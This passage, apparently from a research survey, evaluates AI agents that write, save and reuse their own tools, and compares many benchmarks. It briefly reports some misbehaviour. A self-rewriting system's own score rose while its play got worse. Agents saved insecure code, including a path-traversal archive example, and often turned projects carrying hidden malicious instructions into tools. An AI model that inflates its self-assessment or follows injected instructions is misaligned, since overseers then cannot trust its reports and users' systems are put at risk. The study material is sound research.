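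The researchers also tested two other rewards. With outcome rewards alone, the agent completed 55.4% of scenarios. With a bonus for completing both tasks, whether or not it reused a function, it completed 56.6% but used its library even less. They suggest that this bonus reinforced working without the library because, early in training, the agent often completed both tasks without reusing anything. A reward for success in later tasks therefore has to depend on reuse to encourage it.

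Training on all three tasks of a scenario in sequence lowered the share of completed scenarios to 54.8%. One possible reason is that the agent writes most of the useful functions during the first task, so the later tasks add little practice at writing. The libraries also differ more between rollouts as the sequence gets longer, which makes comparisons within a group of rollouts noisier.

SAGE's main results also depend on an unrealistic advantage. The system uses AppWorld's labels to give the agent only the functions from the current scenario, whereas a real assistant would have to find them itself. Finding functions through earlier tasks with similar wording worked almost as well, with 60.1% of scenarios completed, but tasks in the same AppWorld scenario have nearly identical wording. When the agent searched the functions themselves, much as DynaSaur does, it completed 56.0% of scenarios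 and 66.3% of tasks. Its task completion rate was about five percentage points lower than the same agent's rate without saved functions.

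## Whether created tools work and are used again

A saved tool helps later only if its code is right for new inputs, and if the agent finds it, calls it correctly and replaces it when it stops working. Researchers have found failures at every stage of a tool's life:

| Stage | What can go wrong | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The code doesn't start, or the schema is unclear | Trial launches, comparison with a reference schema |
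| Testing | The tool passes its check but fails on other inputs | Hidden test inputs |
| Storing | Duplicates or insecure code enter the library | Library size, security review |
| Finding | The agent overlooks a suitable tool | Success rates as the library grows |
| Calling | Another part of the system overrides a correct result | Records of each call |
| Revising | A repair for one case breaks another | The same tasks before and after the change |
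| Deleting | An outdated tool stays in use | Repeated checks of old tools |

### Writing a tool from a description

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write both the schemas and the code for tools from a plain description. The benchmark was built from 86 working MCP servers, which are programs that each offer a set of related tools. One server, for example, has a tool for searching Airbnb listings and another for showing the details of a listing. The benchmark covers 508 tools, with 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests, which call a tool with set inputs and compare its output with the expected one.

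The evaluation first checks whether the server starts and returns a readable list of tools. It then matches the created tools to the original ones by their names and parameters. If $P$ is the share of created tools that match an original and $R$ is the share of originals that have a match, the schema score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the original server has six tools and the model writes five, four of which match, then $P$ is 0.8, $R$ is 0.67 and the score is 0.73. The created tools then go through unit tests, some of which use invalid or extreme inputs. Finally, a fixed model, Qwen3-14B, tries to complete tasks with the created tools, and a judge model compares the results with those from the original tools.

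Each model wrote its servers in a single attempt and also in a loop of up to ten steps, in which it could run the code and repair it:

| Model | Server starts | Schema score | Unit tests with hard cases | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one attempt | 0.759 | 0.688 | 0.161 | 0.372 |
| GPT-5.1, with repair | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.246 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one attempt | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.103 |
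| Gemini 3 Flash, with repair | 0.977 | 0.912 | 0.255 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-8B, one attempt | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-8B, with repair | 0.694 | 0.646 | 0.121 | 0.332 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that small early flaws grow into large losses. For example, the Airbnb schema requires dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD. If a created schema left that out, an agent might enter "5 March" and get no results, even though the code was correct. Failures can also compound because the average task uses three different tools. If each tool worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work only 51% of the time.

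But the table shows that many of the early flaws were substantial. With one attempt, Gemini 3 Flash produced servers that started in only 14% of launches, and a server that doesn't start fails every later test. Repair fixed most of these failures. After repair, the largest drop was between the schema score (0.912) and the unit test score (0.255), so the main problem was what the tools did rather than how their schemas described them.

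The unit-test scores are also more lenient than they sound. Under the paper's formula, half of each score depends on whether the output has the expected fields and half on how similar its text is to the expected output, so a weather tool that returned the wrong temperature in the right field would lose few points. The task-success formula gives 0 whenever the original tools achieve a perfect score, so the task-success figures are a better guide to how the models rank than to how often they succeed.

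### Tools that run but give wrong answers

An agent can complete a task and still save a tool that doesn't work. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measures this in 11-task sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Some tasks require an ability that none of the supplied tools has, such as decoding an unfamiliar file format. Later tasks require the same ability or combine it with others.

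Researchers saved 222 tools that agents had created using three methods and ran each on 10 to 22 inputs the agents had never seen. Of these, 215 (96.8%) gave no correct answers. Human-written reference tools passed every test. While creating the tools, the agents still completed 31% to 34% of the tasks that had reliable checks.

The two results are compatible because the check during a session covers only the answer to the current task. A decoder may work on the one file in that task and fail on every other file. In a separate run with a Claude Sonnet model, a session scored 95% while relying on a decoder that failed all of its hidden tests, though it had passed half of the tests the agent wrote for it.

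It is less clear whether the faulty tools helped the agents complete tasks. In the main experiment, an agent that created no tools completed 33.7% of the tasks, about the same as the other agents. With the simplest method of tool creation, 36 of the 54 recorded reuses of earlier tools occurred in tasks that the agent failed. But the agent that had only the supplied tools also failed about two-thirds of its tasks, so created tools can't explain all the failures.

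The figure of 96.8% may also overstate how much of the code was wrong. The hidden tests cover the whole ability a task requires, but an agent may split the work among several small functions. One function from the Sonnet runs, `hmac_sha256`, computes a standard authentication code and scored 0 for correctness. If it was tested on the whole job, even a correct version would have failed. Passing was still possible for Haiku, which wrote a record-checking tool that passed every hidden test for correctness in all three repetitions of one session.

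Most of these tools would pass a check that only requires the code to run. Hidden questions like SMITH's are better suited to finding this kind of fault.

### How often agents reuse their tools

Saving a correct tool helps only if the agent calls it again. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for reuse in two systems that had been reported to benefit from building libraries. One was LEGO-Prover, which writes mathematical proofs for a proof-checking program and saves lemmas, or intermediate results, for later proofs. It had saved more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts for its successful attempts, and only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions.

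The other system was TroVE, which the researchers ran again on MATH. Its final libraries held 15 functions. Only two, which test for prime numbers and perfect squares, contributed to later correct solutions, a total of three times in 3,201 questions. When the researchers prevented TroVE from reusing functions but kept the 15 attempts per question, accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

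A lemma could still help as an example that the model adapts rather than copies. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this by measuring how closely parts of each solution resembled the saved lemmas. With GPT-4o mini, LEGO-Prover copied a lemma exactly in 13 of 189 successful proofs, so the model could use what it had saved. But the lemmas it retrieved were no more likely to resemble parts of two or more solutions than the lemmas it hadn't retrieved. The retrieved lemmas were apparently too specific, like many of DynaSaur's functions.

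The library was also expensive. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as an attempt with a simpler method that had no library, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. In the largest test with GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of the problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%, with 50 attempts each. At roughly equal cost, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 23.8%. With GPT-4o mini at equal cost, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% and the simpler method solved 35.9%.

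The re-evaluation of TroVE by Sesterhenn and colleagues supports the same conclusion. TroVE's remaining lead of one percentage point on MATH was not statistically significant across five runs. At least one of 15 attempts was right on 44% of problems with TroVE and 43% with the model without a toolbox. This measure removes the effect of how a system chooses its final answer. Preliminary results on three sets of questions about tables were similar.

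These studies are strong evidence against two systems, but weaker evidence against tool libraries in general. TroVE used CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that was already old in 2024. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that MATH's questions are too varied for reusing tools to help much, and that Python's standard packages already contain most of what the questions have in common.

Newer systems partly answer the criticism. SAGE's library reduced the number of steps its agent needed, which extra computation can't explain, but SAGE's tasks come in groups of three that are nearly alike. Each of SMITH's functions serves many questions, but the test assigns each function to the right questions. In *CUAWright*, GPT-5.6 Sol reran about a quarter of its saved files, though only within the same task.

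Agents reuse tools when tasks repeat, which can save effort. There is much less evidence that a tool library helps them when tasks vary.

### Finding a tool in a large library

A larger library offers more tools to reuse but makes the right one harder to find. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that searching a simple list can become less effective once it holds somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills. In much of the recent research, a skill is a saved set of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached, so some skills are created tools and others are only written advice.

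The best libraries in *SkillFlow* (2026) usually contained one or a few skills that the agent kept revising to cover new cases. Weaker models often accumulated overlapping skills without comparable gains. This is another reason to be wary of a high creation count, because ten functions for opening slightly different spreadsheets are harder to search and maintain than one function that handles them all.

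### Whether saved skills help with later tasks

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn experience into skills that help with harder, related tasks. The benchmark has 180 tasks in 30 families. One family requires the agent to retrieve every page of results from an online service instead of only the first.

The agent attempts three tasks from each family, and a separate model call writes or revises a skill using a record of each attempt and test feedback. The skill library is then frozen, and the agent attempts three harder tasks from each family. In one, the need for the skill is hidden in a broader request. Another includes a tempting shortcut, and the third requires several skills together.

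The next table gives average success on these 90 harder tasks across ten models. The figures for skills follow from the average changes that Lei and colleagues report:

| What the agent kept | Success on harder tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% |
| Its own skills, revised after failures | 32.1% |
| Its own skills, revised after every attempt | 35.1% |
| Skills prepared by the researchers, never revised | 32.2% |
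| Shortened records of its earlier attempts | 37.6% |

Skills that the agent revised only after failures made eight of the ten models worse. A test that only repeats the learning tasks can miss this harm. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 38.9% of the learning tasks without skills and 48.9% when it repeated them with its final library, but its success on the harder tasks fell from 37.8% to 32.2%.

The shortened records worked better than the skills, which suggests that writing a skill discards useful details. The differences are small, though. With 90 tasks per model, the gap between keeping records and keeping nothing is fewer than three tasks.

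In another version of the experiment, closer to tool creation, each revision had to add or update a script, a reference document or another supporting file. The libraries grew, but average success was 1.1 percentage points lower than with no skills. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 35.6% to 27.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 37.8% to 40.0%. Lei and colleagues suggest that many of the added files contained details from one task that didn't apply to others.

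Models may write better skills when they have some experience of the task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered success by an average of 1.3 percentage points in an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, where the models wrote them before attempting the task.

### Correct tools that fail together

An agent can also get a worse result even when it finds and calls tools that work individually. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Artifact-to-Capability* by applying Voyager's method to Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote seven skills and a script that selects which to call.

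On 1,756 fixed board positions, the full set of skills found a good move in 459 positions where the first version had failed, and failed in 73 where it had succeeded. But the agent lost all 20 games against a program that looks two moves ahead. In every game, it had a chance to win with its next move and blocked the opponent instead. The fault was in the order of the script's checks, roughly like this:

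```python
def choose_move(board):
    block = find_opponent_win(board)
    if block:
        return block
    win = find_own_win(board)
    if win:
        return win
    return create_open_three(board)
```

When both players are one move from winning, the function returns a block instead of the winning move because it checks for blocks first. The opponent had two ways to win in these positions, so blocking one didn't help. Checking for the agent's own win first would have solved the problem.

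The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent games would. But even one clear example shows that testing each tool separately can miss a serious fault. Researchers also need to record which tools the agent calls and whether its final action reflects a tool's correct result.

### Revising and deleting tools

Revision can repair a tool or damage it. Ban and colleagues also tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own strategy code, with the same game and opponent:

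| Version | Games won out of 20 | Fixed positions with a good move |
|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 20 | 48.7% |
| OB-3 | 19 | 70.5% |
| OB-5 | 9 | 64.6% |
| OB-6 | 0 | 63.0% |
| OB-7 | 0 | 63.0% |

OB-5, the next version after OB-3, failed in 103 more positions and improved in none, yet the system's own score for its progress rose. The table also shows a limit of the test, since the starting strategy won every game despite finding a good move in the fewest positions.

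Repeated repairs can also make a skill too specific. In *SKILL-KD* (2026), a skill for editing spreadsheets grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including rules about individual cells such as P6 and Q6. In another case, a revision fixed an error but weakened earlier instructions for calculating bonuses. Rerunning old tasks after each revision can expose such damage. According to *SkillFlow*, models differ more in how well they repair bad skills than in how well they write new ones.

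A tool can stop working even if nobody changes it, because the websites, packages and file formats it depends on can change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillGuard, which lists a skill's assumptions about its environment and checks whether they still hold. With the strongest model tested, it found 76% of known problems with no false alarms. Simpler checks, which didn't consider how the skill used each service or setting, gave false alarms 40% of the time.

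A library also needs a rule for removing tools. MetaForge protects the tools that its agent uses unusually often, but a frequently used tool can still be wrong. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) instead admits new skills on trial and repeatedly tests them on fixed tasks. If a skill's success rate stays well below its level at admission, the system withdraws it and keeps it as a draft for later repair. This addresses faults that a single check at creation can't find, but it requires more testing.

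### Insecure tools that later tasks trust

A saved tool may give correct results and still be dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to unpack an archive, and it saves this function:

```python
import tarfile

def extract_archive(path: str, folder: str) -> None:
    """Extract a tar archive to a folder."""
    with tarfile.open(path) as archive:
        archive.extractall(folder)
```

The function works on an ordinary archive, but an attacker can prepare one containing a file named `../etc/passwd`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder". In older versions of Python, the function could then write outside the chosen folder and overwrite other files. Because the function worked before, it may seem safe when the agent later uses it on an archive from a stranger.

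*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) includes this situation as one of 25 test cases, each based on a different security weakness. In each case, a harmless task gives the agent a reason to create a tool, and a similar but riskier task follows. On average across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in the second task in 65.5% of cases. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o.

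The tool was insecure in 34.5% of cases on average. In another 31%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a necessary check. Scanning the code when the agent saves it could therefore prevent only about half of the failures.

In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records. The tool worked as designed, but it left in ages and postcodes, which could help to identify patients.

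These rates don't show how often ordinary use would be unsafe, because Shao and colleagues designed every case around a known weakness. With only 25 cases, each one changes a model's rate by four percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the results, including its own. The experiment also doesn't compare these agents with agents that write new code for the second task. Those agents might make the same mistakes, so the added danger of storing the tool is unknown.

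The researchers recommend scanning each new tool for weaknesses and having a model check it again whenever the agent reuses it for a different purpose, but they didn't test this. In a related experiment, they hid malicious instructions in popular software projects from the internet and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7% of the time. Telling it in the prompt to assess safety first raised that to 69%.

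### Paying for a tool before it proves useful

A creation reward arrives when the agent writes a tool, but most of the tool's value depends on what happens afterwards. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose $n$ later tasks could use the tool, the agent finds and calls it with probability $f$, and it works correctly with probability $w$. If a correct result adds $b$ to the agent's success and a faulty one subtracts $h$, and writing the tool costs $c$, its expected value is

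$$V = n f\,[\,w b - (1-w)h\,] - c$$

For example, an agent might have a 30% chance of calling a tool it created in each of ten later tasks. Each call adds 0.1 to the tool's value if it works and subtracts 0.1 if it fails, and a further 0.05 is subtracted once. The tool's expected value is 0.19 if it works 90% of the time, but −0.11 if it works 40% of the time, because it then fails more often than it works. A fixed bonus of 0.5 for creating a tool would be the same in both cases.

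SEARL's creation reward is the closest to such a fixed bonus, since any tool in a valid format earns it. MetaForge also requires a correct answer and a passed check, but neither requirement tests whether the tool works on new inputs. SMITH estimates $w$ with hidden questions, but it always gives the evaluator the tool, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would find the tool. SAGE gives its reward only if the agent calls the function in the next task and completes that task, so the reward tracks the tool's real use much more closely.

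A more accurate reward would be based on the difference in success on later tasks with and without the tool, measured over enough uses to include faults that appear late. It would also have to penalise security weaknesses, since an insecure tool can earn all of these rewards. Such training would be expensive and might not work well, since SAGE's results already fell when its developers extended each training sequence from two tasks to three.

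## How much created tools extend what agents can do

Created tools can let an agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before, or solve the same tasks with fewer steps, tokens or errors. An agent that can only call a fixed set of tools gets the first benefit when it starts writing functions. An agent that can already run any code gets mainly the second benefit from saving its functions, because it could have written the same code again.

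### A small test of the argument

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a CSV file, a plain-text table, with 400,000 rows. It asks an agent how many different customers it has. If the agent has only a file reader and a calculator, it can't answer, because the file is too long for its context and the calculator can't compare names. An agent that can also run Python could write this:

```python
import csv

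def count_distinct(path: str, column: str) -> int:
    """Count the different values in one column of a CSV file."""
    with open(path, newline="") as file:
        return len({row[column] for row in csv.DictReader(file)})
```

A third agent writes the same function and saves it. The token counts below are rough:

| Agent | First question | Each similar question later |
|---|---|---|
| File reader and calculator | Can't answer | Can't answer |
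| The same tools and Python | Writes about 60 tokens of code | Writes about 60 tokens again, perhaps with a mistake |
| The same tools, Python and a library | Writes about 60 tokens of code | Writes a call of about 15 tokens |

All the gain in reach comes from being able to run new code. Saving the function changes only the last column.

Many experiments compare an agent that has a fixed toolset with one that can write functions and keep them, so they measure the gains from writing and keeping functions together. DynaSaur's ablation is an exception, because it tested function-writing with and without a library.

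Code also can't supply everything an agent needs. To find damaged parcels in the shop's photographs, the agent needs a trained vision model. It needs a sensor to measure the warehouse's temperature and permission to open the payroll file. If nobody recorded why customers left, the data don't exist. An agent's code can request these things from an outside service, but only if the service exists and the agent has access to it.

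### How economy can raise a score

A gain in economy can look like a gain in reach on a benchmark, because benchmarks limit an agent's steps or attempts. Suppose a task needs five pieces of code, and the agent writes each one correctly 90% of the time. If it has saved and tested versions that work 99% of the time, its chance of getting all five right rises sharply:

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59 \qquad\qquad 0.99^5 \approx 0.95$$

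The agent without the library could still solve the task, though. If it had four independent attempts and could recognise a right answer, its chance of success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.59)^4 \approx 0.97$$

An agent with only a file reader and a calculator can't do a task that requires other tools, however many attempts it gets. To separate the gain from created tools from the gain from extra attempts, researchers have to give the agent without a tool library the same budget. When Sesterhenn and colleagues did this for TroVE, nearly all of its lead disappeared.

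### Agents that can already run code

*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the better tests of this kind. Yunjue Agent divides its work between several instances of a language model. A manager chooses tools from the library and requests new ones, a developer writes them in Python, and an executor uses them to answer the question. After each batch of questions, the system merges tools that do the same job.

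The researchers compared this system with a plain agent that had a Python interpreter and saved nothing. Both used GPT-5 and answered the same 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects. The ranges cover four runs of Yunjue Agent with different batch sizes:

| | Python interpreter | Yunjue Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40.0% | 47.5–51.5% |
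| Successful tool calls | 81.8% | 99.1–99.9% |
| Tokens per tool call | 518 | 108–188 |
| Cost per question | $0.71 | $0.59–0.74 |

Yunjue Agent answered 15 to 23 more questions correctly than the plain agent at about the same cost. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to failed calls. The plain agent ran into missing packages, and its context filled up with error messages, which made its later reasoning worse. If this explanation is right, the library helped by preventing mistakes in code that the plain agent could also write.

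However, the two agents differ in more than whether they save tools. Yunjue's manager advises the executor on how to use each tool, and the developer's failed attempts stay out of the executor's context. The experiment does not isolate the value of the library, because it has no version of Yunjue Agent that writes tools in the same way but deletes them after each question.

The gain was smaller in a test of agents that work in a terminal. *OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which agents can write their own tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the paper's agent scored 78.4% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Two other agents with the same model, Droid and Simple Codex, scored 77.3% and 75.1%. Each score has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so the lead over Droid could easily be chance.

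OpenSage did much better on CyberGym, where agents reproduce known security flaws in software. Replacing its whole tool system with a plain terminal lowered its score substantially. But that system includes ready-made programs for analysing code, and the researchers didn't test the created tools separately. The agent created only 39 tools across 300 tasks, so the ready-made programs may account for much of the difference. The researchers also observed that current models use features such as tool-writing inconsistently and sometimes misuse them.

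### Adding created tools to a good toolset

In *TOOLSMITH*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what created tools add when an agent already has useful ones. Their agent answers questions about images by searching the web. It starts with eight ready-made tools: three for searching, four for examining images and one for running code.

The researchers looked for gaps in the agent's toolset by running it on 9,174 training questions and having a model pick out the failures that a new tool might have prevented. They grouped similar failures and had GPT-5 write tools for up to 500 of the groups. They added a tool to the library if it ran without errors, passed a model's code review and didn't duplicate an existing tool. This produced 264 tools for $41.44. For each test question, the agent had its eight original tools and the ten created tools whose descriptions best matched the question.

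The tests used three benchmarks related to the training questions and ten others. Each score is an average of three runs:

| Model | Benchmarks | No tools | Eight ready-made tools | With created tools too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Related | 22.6% | 47.9% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Related | 32.9% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | Related | 50.5% | 51.8% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Other | 17.0% | 26.6% | 27.9% |
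| Qwen3-VL-32B | Other | 20.4% | 31.3% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5 | Other | 30.4% | 39.8% | 42.2% |

Created tools added 1 to 3 points, while the ready-made tools added as many as 25. (GPT-5's scores are lower than they could be because it often refuses to identify people in photographs.)

ToolSmith's created tools can't give the agent a new source of information, because GPT-5 is instructed to build them from the ready-made tools and not to call outside services directly. They mainly help by making the agent do things in the right order. One question shows a picture of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and asks when "he" gave $50 million to create the Hastings Initiative. With only the ready-made tools, the agent searched the web without first identifying the man, and it credited the gift to Eric Schmidt. A created tool identified Hastings first, and the next search found the year. The agent could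 have done this without the new tool, since it already had reverse image search.

The two versions of the agent also don't do equal amounts of work. Each can make up to 15 tool calls per question, but one call to a created tool can run several ready-made ones, so some of the gain may come from extra searches.

Poor tools made the agent perform worse. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the tools instead of GPT-5, all three models scored lower with those tools than with the eight ready-made tools alone, on both benchmarks Sun and colleagues used for this test. Some losses with GPT-5's tools had a similar cause. The agent had already found the right answer with a ready-made tool but accepted a wrong answer from a created tool.

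### Software agents

Some agents that fix software bugs have improved considerably by writing tools, even though they could already run code. In *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), an agent writes tools while it works on a bug. It solved 75.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 45.8% of the harder SWE-Bench Pro. In the paper's ablations, creating tools raised the share of problems solved and added little overhead.

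Robeyns et al. (2025, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*) let an agent with basic coding tools edit its own program, and its score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. This is the best counterexample to the idea that agents that can already run code have little left to gain, because the agent could run the same commands before and after its edits. But it could rewrite any part of itself, including its instructions, so the contribution of new tools is unknown. The result still shows that working more efficiently can help a great deal on long tasks, where an awkward way of editing files can use up the whole budget.

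### Starting with an empty library

Creating tools can extend what agents can do more when they start with few or no ready-made ones. In its main tests, Yunjue Agent used Gemini 3 Pro and started with an empty tool library. It created 97 tools while answering the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Across all five benchmarks, its most used tools included ones for searching the web, fetching the text of a page and evaluating mathematical expressions, so it largely rebuilt the toolset that people usually supply.

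Li and colleagues' agent started "from zero" only in the sense that it had no saved functions. It had several things that code can't create. Li and colleagues gave it internet access and a ready-made tool for understanding images, and its instructions for writing tools are written as if keys for online services are available.

Yunjue Agent scored 73.5% on DeepSearchQA, which requires long web searches, and 65.0% on FinSearchComp, which has questions about financial data. Gemini 3 Pro with web search and a Python interpreter scored 56.6% and 49.9% on the same two benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores were closer, at 48.0% for Yunjue Agent and 45.8% for Gemini. The Gemini figures come from other organisations' reports, so differences in prompts and budgets may account for some of these gaps.

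A further experiment separates reach from economy more clearly. The researchers started Yunjue Agent on four benchmarks with the library it had built for Humanity's Last Exam:

| Benchmark | New tools, empty library | New tools, existing library | Accuracy, empty library | Accuracy, existing library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 34 | 23 | 73.5% | 74.6% |
| FinSearchComp | 18 | 8 | 65.0% | 65.4% |
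| xbench-ScienceQA | 13 | 0 | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 16 | 0 | 59.7% | 60.6% |

The existing library reduced the number of new tools from 81 to 31 but made little difference to accuracy. The largest gain, on xbench-ScienceQA, was about four of its 100 questions. The agent could create any tool it lacked, so the library mostly saved it the work of creating tools.

The library mattered more when the researchers prevented the agent from creating new tools. They gave it versions of the library from four points in its run through Humanity's Last Exam and tested each version on 200 questions. Accuracy rose sharply between the versions from 10% and 40% of the way through the run, then improved only slightly. Yunjue's instructions forbid tools that run arbitrary code, so with tool creation switched off, the agent could only call the tools it was given. Each useful tool in the library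 could then let it do something it otherwise couldn't.

Li and colleagues also propose a measure of when a library is complete enough. If $c_i$ is the number of tools the agent created for question $i$ and $u_i$ is the number of tool calls it made, the measure after $t$ questions is

$$L_t = \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_t}{u_1 + \dots + u_t}$$

The number of tools an agent has created, divided by the number of tool calls it has made, is 0.01 for an agent with 50 tools and 5,000 calls. This ratio falls whenever the agent creates fewer tools per call on the newest question than its average so far. On Humanity's Last Exam, it levelled off after about 1,000 questions. A low ratio suggests that the agent's tool library is nearly complete, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so an agent that kept calling a useless tool would also have a low ratio.

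### A library of calculations

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains from created tools. When an agent in the paper's system, UCT, needs a tool that doesn't exist, it requests one. A separate process writes the code and a test, runs them and has another model review the result. Between tasks, UCT merges similar tools and removes those that agents rarely use or that often fail.

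The researchers built the library in advance from a large collection of questions, without using the correct answers. It has 207 tools, mostly for calculations in areas such as algebra, geometry and statistics. They tested it on 959 questions about mathematics, science and general images. The results are for Qwen3-VL-235B:

| Method | Mathematics | Science | General images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
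| No tools | 57.0% | 78.8% | 48.2% | 60.2% |
| Code interpreter | 57.0% | 30.4% | 52.7% | 49.2% |
| CREATOR | 71.9% | 78.3% | 48.2% | 67.5% |
| CRAFT | 73.4% | 77.1% | 53.1% | 69.1% |
| UCT | 90.3% | 87.1% | 65.7% | 83.2% |

(The paper gives CRAFT's average on general images as 49.0%, but its scores on the three parts of that category imply 53.1%.)

The code interpreter is a poor baseline. An agent that ignored the interpreter would have scored 78.8% on science instead of 30.4%, so something about the setup must have hindered the model. CREATOR is a better baseline for code without a library, because it writes a new function for each question. UCT beat CREATOR by 18 points in mathematics. Any Python program could do the calculations in UCT's library, so UCT probably led because its code was more reliable.

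The overall gain has other causes too. UCT comes with ready-made tools for searching the web and identifying objects in images, and these could explain much of its gain over the model without tools on general images. UCT also used computation to build and review its library, which the comparison leaves out. And the researchers removed questions that a model could answer from memory, so the gain would be smaller on a more ordinary mix of questions.

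In the ablation, UCT scored 69.1% without the reviewing model and 77.3% with it. Merging and removing tools then raised the score to 83.2%. But the scores without the reviewing model are identical to CRAFT's in every category, which suggests that the researchers used the same results for both. If so, the ablation doesn't show how much the reviewing model contributed.

UCT's agents reused their tools far more than DynaSaur's did. In the test, UCT's agents used 93.1% of their tools at least once and 77.1% at least ten times. Many of the test questions call for similar calculations, which makes a tool library especially useful.

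### Alita and the GAIA leaderboard

Alita, a general-purpose agent from 2025, starts with a web-browsing agent and a few tools for planning, writing and running scripts. It looks for useful open-source code online, turns it into tools and keeps the ones that work. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, it answered 75.15% of GAIA's validation questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 67.36% for OpenAI's Deep Research, which uses a different model. Alita's other published score, 87.27%, counts a question as solved if any of three attempts was right, according to *Autogenesis*.

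Differences between models can easily hide the effect of tools on GAIA. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one agent framework scored 30.3% with Claude Opus 4 and 64.8% with the same model at a high reasoning setting. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the framework scored 56.4%, or 64.2% with high reasoning. Alita scored 72.73% with the same main model, a lead of at least 8 points, but it also used GPT-4o, and the two agents have different search tools and budgets.

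### Which comparisons hold the model and compute equal

| Comparison | Gain in points | Same model? | Equal compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yunjue Agent and a Python interpreter | 7.5 to 11.5 | Yes | Similar cost per question |
| Yunjue Agent and published Gemini 3 Pro scores | 2.2 to 16.9 | Yes | Unknown |
| OpenSage and Droid | 1.1 | Yes | Same benchmark limits |
| ToolSmith and eight ready-made tools | 1.0 to 3.0 | Yes | Same limit on calls, but created tools can do more per call |
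| UCT and CREATOR | 15.7 | Yes | No |
| Alita and Deep Research | 7.8 | No | No |

The comparison of Yunjue Agent with a Python interpreter is the most informative because it used the same model at a similar cost, but it covers only 200 questions. In every row except perhaps ToolSmith's, the systems differ in more than whether they save tools. ToolSmith's gains are also among the smallest, which fits the prediction that created tools add little to what an agent can do when it already has code and good tools.

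### Problems that agents also solve without tools

An agent can call a tool and answer correctly even when the tool made no difference. In an example from *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), DeepEyesV2 or a similar agent had to name the material of a glove in a photograph. The agent wrote code that only reloaded the original picture, then answered correctly. A model without tools also got the answer right.

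To find out how common this is, the researchers studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that write code to edit images and do calculations. They tested each agent normally and then with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a separate model on questions from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, but without tool calls. The tests covered photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics.

At least one of the two models without tools solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. The next table covers only questions on which the agent called a tool, and compares its answers with its own answers when it couldn't use code:

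| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Tools changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The agents also used more tokens with tools. DeepEyesV2 averaged 445 tokens per question with tools and 413 without, and Thyme averaged 272 with tools and 259 without.

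The figures of 93.2% and 96.0% somewhat overstate how dispensable the tools were, because a problem counts as solvable without tools if either of two models solves it, which gives two chances to solve it that way. Tools also clearly helped on some benchmarks. When Guo and colleagues forbade code, DeepEyesV2's score fell from 88.1% to 83.3% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, but rose from 814 to 866 on a text-recognition benchmark.

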